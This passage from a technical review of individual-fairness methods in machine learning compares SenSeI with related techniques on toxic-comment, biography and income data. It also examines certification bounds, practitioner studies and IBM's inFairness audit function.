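GLIF did better than SenSeI on both accuracy and consistency for toxic comments. For biographies, it gained consistency but lost more accuracy than SenSeI. Petersen and colleagues warn that the methods are not directly comparable, because GLIF uses the unlabelled test inputs and SenSeI does not. In deployment, a person's GLIF score therefore depends on who else is in the graph, which may be awkward where people have a right to an explanation of their own score. To score a newcomer, GLIF holds the existing outputs fixed and computes one new one, so the operator has to keep the earlier cases on file.

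### Decision trees and rankings

SenSR and SenSeI find similar inputs by following the model's gradient, which rules out decision trees. A tree's output is constant over regions of the input space and jumps at their edges, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. This matters for tabular data, where gradient boosting is popular. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021) adapted it to fit a distributionally robust loss in *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting*, which makes their method closer to SenSR than to SenSeI. They proved that the method converges and that its results carry over to new data, and they tested it on three tasks. The *Papers implemented* page of IBM's inFairness documentation does not list the paper, so users of that library need separate code.

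SenSTIR, introduced in *Individually Fair Ranking* (Bower, Eftekhari and colleagues, 2021), builds directly on SenSeI to handle rankings, such as lists of job candidates. It trains a model that maps each query to a probability distribution over rankings, using a transport-based penalty to push the model to give similar queries similar distributions. Bower and colleagues found that this can also spread exposure fairly across groups, whereas methods that target group exposure do not necessarily treat similar individuals alike.

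The class in IBM's *inFairness.fairalgo.senstir* module takes ρ, ε and the two distances, as SenSeI does. It also requires the number of random samples used to estimate the gradient of ranking quality. The documentation mistakenly describes the class as an implementation of SenSR, though it cites the correct paper.

### Metrics from a causal model

SenSeI's metric for the income data relies on correlations with gender. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) instead derives its metric from a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each attribute as a function of its causes plus random noise.

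In one of their examples, gender affects education, and both affect income. A man has education 1 and income 1 in arbitrary units. A woman with the same underlying talents would have education 0 and income −2. The two are 4 apart under an ordinary distance on education and income, but 0 apart under the causal metric. Because the example is linear, a change of gender shifts everyone by the same amounts, so a SenSeI user could treat that shift as a sensitive direction. In a nonlinear model, the shift varies from person to person, so a single direction cannot capture it.

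Ehyaei and colleagues also remove the inner search in some cases. For linear causal models, linear predictors and suitable losses, they show that the worst-case loss exactly equals the average of each person's highest loss across the values of the sensitive attribute, plus a penalty on the size of the model's weights. For smooth nonlinear models, they give an approximation.

They tested the method with logistic regression on income data, reoffending data and synthetic data. The share of people with a close counterpart who receives a different decision was lower than under ordinary training and two other methods, with slightly lower accuracy. They did not test SenSeI or SenSR. The objective is still a worst-case loss, so in the example with s and y it would force a = 0, just as SenSR does. The method also requires a causal model that the user is willing to defend.

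The paper cites SenSeI but wrongly groups it with work that it describes as lacking a duality theorem and regularizers. SenSeI has both. The paper's new contributions are the extension to causal metrics and the exact formulas.

### Language models with open-ended output

SenSeI needs a distance between outputs, which is hard to define well for free text. Two answers may give the same advice in different words, or use similar words with a different tone. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, address this with about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They label each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, and train for consistency only where it should not.

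They start from reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores the language model's answers and training favours high scores. Ordinary training of this kind made answers more helpful but increased the differences between groups. One remedy resembles CLP and penalizes differences in next-word probabilities between the two prompts. It did well on multiple-choice and yes/no tests but trailed in open-ended answers, where the model still inserted short demographic phrases.

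The most successful remedy compares average rewards. The researchers take the answers to the "male" prompt, swap the gendered words, and score them under the "female" prompt along with that prompt's own answers. Training then reduces the gap between the two averages, and does the same in the other direction. Because both sets are scored under one prompt, any general tendency of the reward model to score that prompt higher or lower cancels out. Language models that judged the answers rated this version highest, but it slowed the growth of bias without preventing it. Matching rewards also has the same weakness as SenSR's matching of losses, since two quite different answers can earn the same score. Demir and colleagues don't cite SenSeI, but their method has the same aim and both works build on CLP.

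*Metric-Fair Prompting* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses no training. Its prompts give a language model two similar medical exam questions at once, with an instruction to score similar question-and-answer pairs similarly. Accuracy on 1,273 questions rose from 68% to 84% with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. The paper builds on Dwork and colleagues' condition and does not cite SenSeI.

Those figures do not measure fairness, and the paper reports no test of whether answers change with a patient's age, gender or race. Nothing enforces the instruction either. The paper compares the method only with asking one question at a time, so the gain may come from seeing a related question or from the extra review when two answers conflict. The three most similar pairs had similarity scores of 0.96, 0.90 and 0.83, which suggests that most questions had no close match to be consistent with. A user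 who needs evidence of equal treatment would have to run separate counterfactual tests.

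## Judging whether a SenSeI model is fair

A user can test a trained model by changing sensitive details in its inputs and comparing the outputs, or try to prove a limit on R(h). SenSeI does much better on these tests than ordinary training, but only slightly better than rival methods. The limits that can be proved are too loose to certify any of the published models.

### What the tests measure

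Yurochkin and Sun measure prediction consistency on toxic comments by taking each test comment that contains one of 50 identity words and making 49 copies, each with the word replaced by one of the others. The comment counts as consistent only if all 50 versions get the same class. For each biography, they make one copy with the pronouns, titles and name switched to the other gender. For the income task, spouse consistency compares copies that differ in marital status (husband or wife), and gender-and-race consistency compares copies that differ in gender and race.

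The counterfactual token fairness (CTF) score measures changes in the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. For toxic comments, it is the standard deviation of the toxicity probability across the 50 versions, averaged over comments. For biographies, it is the average squared distance between the two sets of occupation probabilities, so scores on the two tasks are not comparable. A comment can be consistent and still raise the CTF score, for example if its toxicity probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.4. A range of 0.49 to 0.51 makes a comment inconsistent but barely affects the score.

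Yurochkin and Sun measure group fairness by the gaps in a model's performance between groups. For toxic comments, they report the standard deviation of accuracy across comments about nine identity groups. For the other two tasks, they compare true positive rates, such as the shares of female and male surgeons whom the model correctly labels as surgeons. They then take the root mean square of the gaps across classes, which gives large gaps more weight.

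A model that always gives the same answer has perfect consistency, so these measures mean little without balanced accuracy beside them.

### Results on toxic comments and biographies

The experiments date from 2020–21 and use small models. For both text tasks, Yurochkin and Sun trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units on BERT embeddings. They ran each method ten times, each time with a new random split of 70% training and 30% test data. These are the averages for toxic comments, with the reported spread for the first two measures:

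| Method | Balanced accuracy | Consistency | CTF score | Spread of accuracy across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.807 ± 0.002 | 0.621 ± 0.014 | 0.072 | 0.081 |
| SenSeI | 0.791 ± 0.005 | 0.773 ± 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.052 |
| SenSR | 0.794 ± 0.003 | 0.729 ± 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| CLP | 0.795 ± 0.006 | 0.763 ± 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.056 |

Compared with ordinary training, SenSeI raised consistency by 15 percentage points and lowered balanced accuracy by 1.6 points. But 23% of the comments still changed class under at least one swap.

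SenSeI's lead over CLP is only one point, and if the ± figures are standard deviations over the ten runs, the standard error of that difference is about two points. Its lead over SenSR is clearer, at a little over two standard errors for consistency and more for the CTF score. SenSeI also had the lowest balanced accuracy of the four methods, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty. Yurochkin and Sun address this by varying ρ, and report that SenSeI had a lower CTF score than CLP at every value they tried. But the same ρ does not make the two penalties equally strong, because SenSeI penalizes the worst change it can find and CLP penalizes a random one.

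In each run, the fair methods had access to a random 25 of the 50 test words during training. The paper does not report separate results for these words and the 25 unseen ones. Some of the gain could come from comments that previously failed only on the familiar words. Testing on the unseen words alone would show more clearly how far the training generalizes.

The biographies task has about 400,000 texts and 28 occupations:

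| Method | Balanced accuracy | Consistency | CTF score | Gender gap (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.842 ± 0.002 | 0.942 ± 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.120 |
| SenSeI | 0.843 ± 0.003 | 0.977 ± 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.086 |
| SenSR | 0.842 ± 0.003 | 0.976 ± 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.087 |
| CLP | 0.841 ± 0.003 | 0.974 ± 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.087 |

SenSeI cut the share of inconsistent biographies from 5.8% to 2.3% without reducing accuracy. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender helps the model avoid misleading correlations between gender and occupation. The three fair methods gave almost the same results here, but CLP needs much less computation than the other two, so it seems the sensible first choice for similar tasks.

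### Results on income

For the income data, Yurochkin and Sun trained a network with 100 hidden units and copied the results for other methods from the SenSR paper. Those methods include ordinary training, SenSR, deleting the sensitive directions, and adversarial debiasing, a group-fairness method.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender-and-race consistency | Gender gap | Race gap |
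|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.179 | 0.089 |
| Deletion | 82.7% | 0.868 | 1.00 | 0.145 | 0.064 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 0.934 | 0.984 | 0.068 | 0.055 |
| SenSeI, ρ = 40 | 76.8% | 0.945 | 0.963 | 0.043 | 0.054 |

SenSeI reduced the gender gap by three quarters compared with ordinary training, but lost 6.1 points of balanced accuracy. Compared with SenSR, it had a smaller gender gap and slightly better spouse consistency, but its balanced accuracy was 2.1 points lower and its predictions were less consistent when gender and race changed. Their race gaps were nearly the same.

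The table also gives SenSeI's result at only one value of ρ, so it doesn't test the method's main selling point, an adjustable trade-off between accuracy and fairness, on this task. The useful comparison would be at SenSR's accuracy of 78.9%, but the table doesn't show which method is fairer at that level.

Perfect gender-and-race consistency is easy to achieve by deleting both columns from the model's input. Spouse consistency is more informative because neither SenSR nor SenSeI uses marital status directly as a sensitive direction.

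### What practitioners chose

A later study used SenSeI to train a full BERT model, not just a small network on its embeddings. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023), Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues, including Yurochkin, asked 24 people with machine learning experience to choose among three classifiers of toxic comments. Model A used ordinary training, Model B used SenSeI, and Model C used a group-fairness constraint that required at least 95% balanced accuracy on the training comments for each of six sets of identity words.

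| Model | Balanced accuracy | Consistency | Average accuracy gap for minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary training | 89.6% | 49.7% | 6.0 points |
| B: SenSeI | 88.3% | 73.6% | 4.5 points |
| C: group-fair training | 88.3% | 72.3% | 4.6 points |

SenSeI again raised consistency by a large amount, 24 points, while lowering balanced accuracy by 1.3 points. The group-fair model came within 1.4 points of SenSeI's consistency without using a similarity metric. This may be because the groups were defined by identity words. A model that flags harmless comments for containing "gay" has low accuracy on that group, so improving its accuracy there also reduces its reliance on the word. The study reports only one model of each kind and no spread across runs, so the order of B and C could easily change in another run.

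The participants saw three sets of results in turn, then ran ten tests of their own. They chose a model to deploy after each stage:

| After seeing | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy by group | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Individual sentences with swapped words | 7 | 16 | 1 |
| Their own tests | 9 | 11 | 4 |

At each of the first three stages, the most popular model was the one trained for the measure shown. Everyone saw the stages in the same order, and Ashktorab and colleagues caution that they did not test for order effects.

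The participants' reasons also show how each view can mislead. All ten people who chose Model A after the group view cited its success at catching toxic comments about minorities. But for one group, it correctly classified 94.2% of the toxic comments and only 59.5% of the harmless ones, so it flagged many ordinary mentions of that group as toxic. After the individual view, one participant objected that Model B "predicts everything as nontoxic". That view had only four sentences, too few to distinguish a consistent classifier from one that rarely flags anything. A fair presentation would show both error rates for each group alongside the counterfactual results.

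### Do counterfactual scores match human judgement?

In *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022) compared fairness scores with people's opinions of individual predictions. They took 900 misclassified texts from a dataset of biographies and 900 from a dataset of online comments. At least three crowdworkers judged whether each prediction showed gender bias, and the majority decided the label. The researchers then calculated how much the classifier's output changed when they swapped the gendered words, a measure close to the CTF score.

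This measure's correlation with the human labels was 0.326 for biographies and 0.214 for comments. Krishna and colleagues' own measure correlated more strongly, at 0.441 and 0.374. It estimates how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word, and gives more weight to words that help a second classifier guess the person's gender, so it can detect indirect signals of gender that remain after pronouns are swapped.

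These correlations are weak partly because the crowdworkers agreed only moderately with one another. They were also judging something somewhat different from what a swap tests. People may see a stereotype when a model labels a female dentist a nurse, even if it would have made the same mistake about a man. The study covered only gender and only misclassified texts, and it did not test SenSeI. It still gives reason to doubt that a low CTF score alone will persuade people that a model's decisions are unbiased.

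### Does the theory certify a trained model?

Yurochkin and Sun state that their theory guarantees "certifiably fair" models. The proposed certificate is R̂(h), the fair regularizer computed on n training examples instead of the whole population. Their Theorem 3.1 limits the error in this estimate. With probability at least 1 − t, every model h in the class under consideration satisfies

|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ 48(J + D_X D_Y/ε)/√n + D_Y √(ln(2/t)/(2n))

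D_X and D_Y are the diameters of the input and output spaces, meaning the largest possible distances between two inputs and between two outputs. J measures how varied the models in the class are. All three must be finite.

The term with 1/ε comes from the variable λ in the dual form of R(h). The optimal λ satisfies λε ≤ R(h) ≤ D_Y, so it is at most D_Y/ε. A smaller ε widens the range of λ over which the estimate has to be accurate.

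With both diameters set to 1, R(h) cannot exceed 1, so an error term of 1 or more makes the certificate useless. Even with J set to 0, the first term for the published settings is as follows:

| Task | ε | Training examples | First error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.01 | about 36,000 | 25.3 |
| Biographies | 0.1 | about 280,000 | 0.91 |
| Toxic comments | 0 | any number | infinite |

Reducing the income figure to 0.1 would take about 2.3 billion examples. The theorem correctly implies that the error approaches zero as the data grow, but it gives no useful guarantee at these sample sizes. The models may still be fair, because the actual error may be far smaller than the bound.

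The paper's guarantee for training has the same error term, multiplied by 2ρ. It also assumes that training finds the best possible model, but the convergence result shows only that training reaches a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer help.

A user can get a much tighter bound by checking one finished model on held-out data. Every fixed λ gives an upper bound on R(h), so the user can choose λ on the training data and then average r_λ over n new examples. Since r_λ lies between 0 and D_Y, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, gives

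R(h) ≤ λε + average of r_λ + D_Y √(ln(1/t)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − t. For 9,000 held-out examples, D_Y = 1 and 95% confidence, the last term is only 0.013. The bound requires the exact value of r_λ for each person, however, and SenSeI's search does not provide it.

### Why the search can miss unfairness

Gradient ascent can stop at a small local peak or on a flat stretch and miss a much larger output difference elsewhere. The computed r_λ is then too low, and so is the estimate of R(h). A low estimate may therefore mean that the model is fair or that the search failed.

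Training makes unfairness harder to detect because it reduces the output differences that the search finds, but not those it misses. A user should repeat the evaluation with more search steps and several random starting points. A higher result would reveal a problem, but an unchanged result would not prove that there is none.

Wicker and colleagues developed bounds that hold without finding the worst case. Their method puts a box around all inputs within a given distance of a person, with a lower and upper limit for each coordinate. It passes these limits through the network layer by layer to bound the output. Within the box, the output can't vary by more than the width of the final range. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Their definition of distributional individual fairness, unlike Yurochkin and Sun's, also allows shifts in the population, and a further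 optimization extends the bound to cover them.

The certification method was tested on US census data, using two-layer networks with 256 neurons per layer. On the income task, an ordinary network trained without the gender column had 82.0% accuracy and a certified bound of 1.000 on the average output change, which rules out nothing. SenSR had 78.2% accuracy and a bound of 0.995. Its bounds on two other tasks were 0.639 and 0.899. A network trained to minimize the bound reached 0.042, but its accuracy fell to 72.5%.

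SenSR could still treat people fairly despite its poor figures, because the box contains inputs that are not actually similar and the bounds become looser as they pass through more neurons. Networks trained without regard to such bounds usually get weak certificates.

Wicker and colleagues did not test SenSeI. SenSeI's text metric would cause a further difficulty because it puts no limit on how far similar inputs can differ along the sensitive directions. In a BERT embedding, these directions generally involve many coordinates, and a box around the set of similar inputs would be unbounded in all of them. A user would first have to decide how far an embedding can plausibly move in a sensitive direction.

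### What IBM's audit function tests

The inFairness package includes an audit function for SenSeI. According to IBM's documentation page *Auditors*, the function computes the ratio of the model's loss on each worst-case input to its loss on the original. It returns the average ratio, not an estimate of R(h), and a lower confidence bound, by default at 95%. It labels the model fair or unfair only if the user supplies a threshold.

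The statistical test behind this comes from Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*. For each of n audit examples, their search moves the input to a similar one with a higher loss. If S is the average loss ratio and V its standard deviation, the test rejects the claim that the model is fair when

S − 1.645 V/√n > δ

The factor 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly rejecting a fair model to about 5% in large samples, provided the audit data were not used in training. Maity and colleagues set δ = 1.25 by analogy with the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, which expects each group's selection rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. They translate this into a requirement that the loss be at most five-fourths of the original.

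A model passes the test unless there is enough evidence that it is unfair, so passing is easier when the audit uses fewer examples. Suppose the average ratio is 1.30 and the standard deviation is 0.8. With 1,000 examples, the lower bound is 1.258 and the model fails. With 400, the lower bound is 1.234 and the model passes. A weak search also makes passing easier. Maity and colleagues found that unfair models failed only when the search ran long enough, and they used 500 steps on the income data.

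Their results on that data, over ten runs, were:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Average test statistic | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.817 | 3.68 | 10 |
| Deletion of sensitive directions | 0.825 | 1.66 | 9 |
| Reductions, a group-fairness method | 0.800 | 5.71 | 10 |
| SenSR | 0.765 | 1.02 | 0 |

The Reductions method nearly eliminated the measured gender gap, but it made individual fairness worse than ordinary training did. That did not happen with the group-fair model in the practitioner study, so the effect of group constraints on individual fairness evidently depends on the task and the method. SenSR's success is less surprising, because its training uses almost the same search for inputs that raise the loss as the test does.

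SenSeI was not among the methods tested, and IBM's version of the audit suits it less well. In IBM's code, the SenSeI auditor searches for the largest change in outputs but scores the result by its loss. Such a change can raise or lower the loss, so ratios below 1 can offset ratios above 1 in the average. It can also leave the loss unchanged, as in the example of the surgeon's two biographies. The auditor has no ε and sets λ to 1 by default. To measure differences in output, the user can call the auditor's search directly and compute d_Y between the outputs for each original input and its worst-case counterpart.
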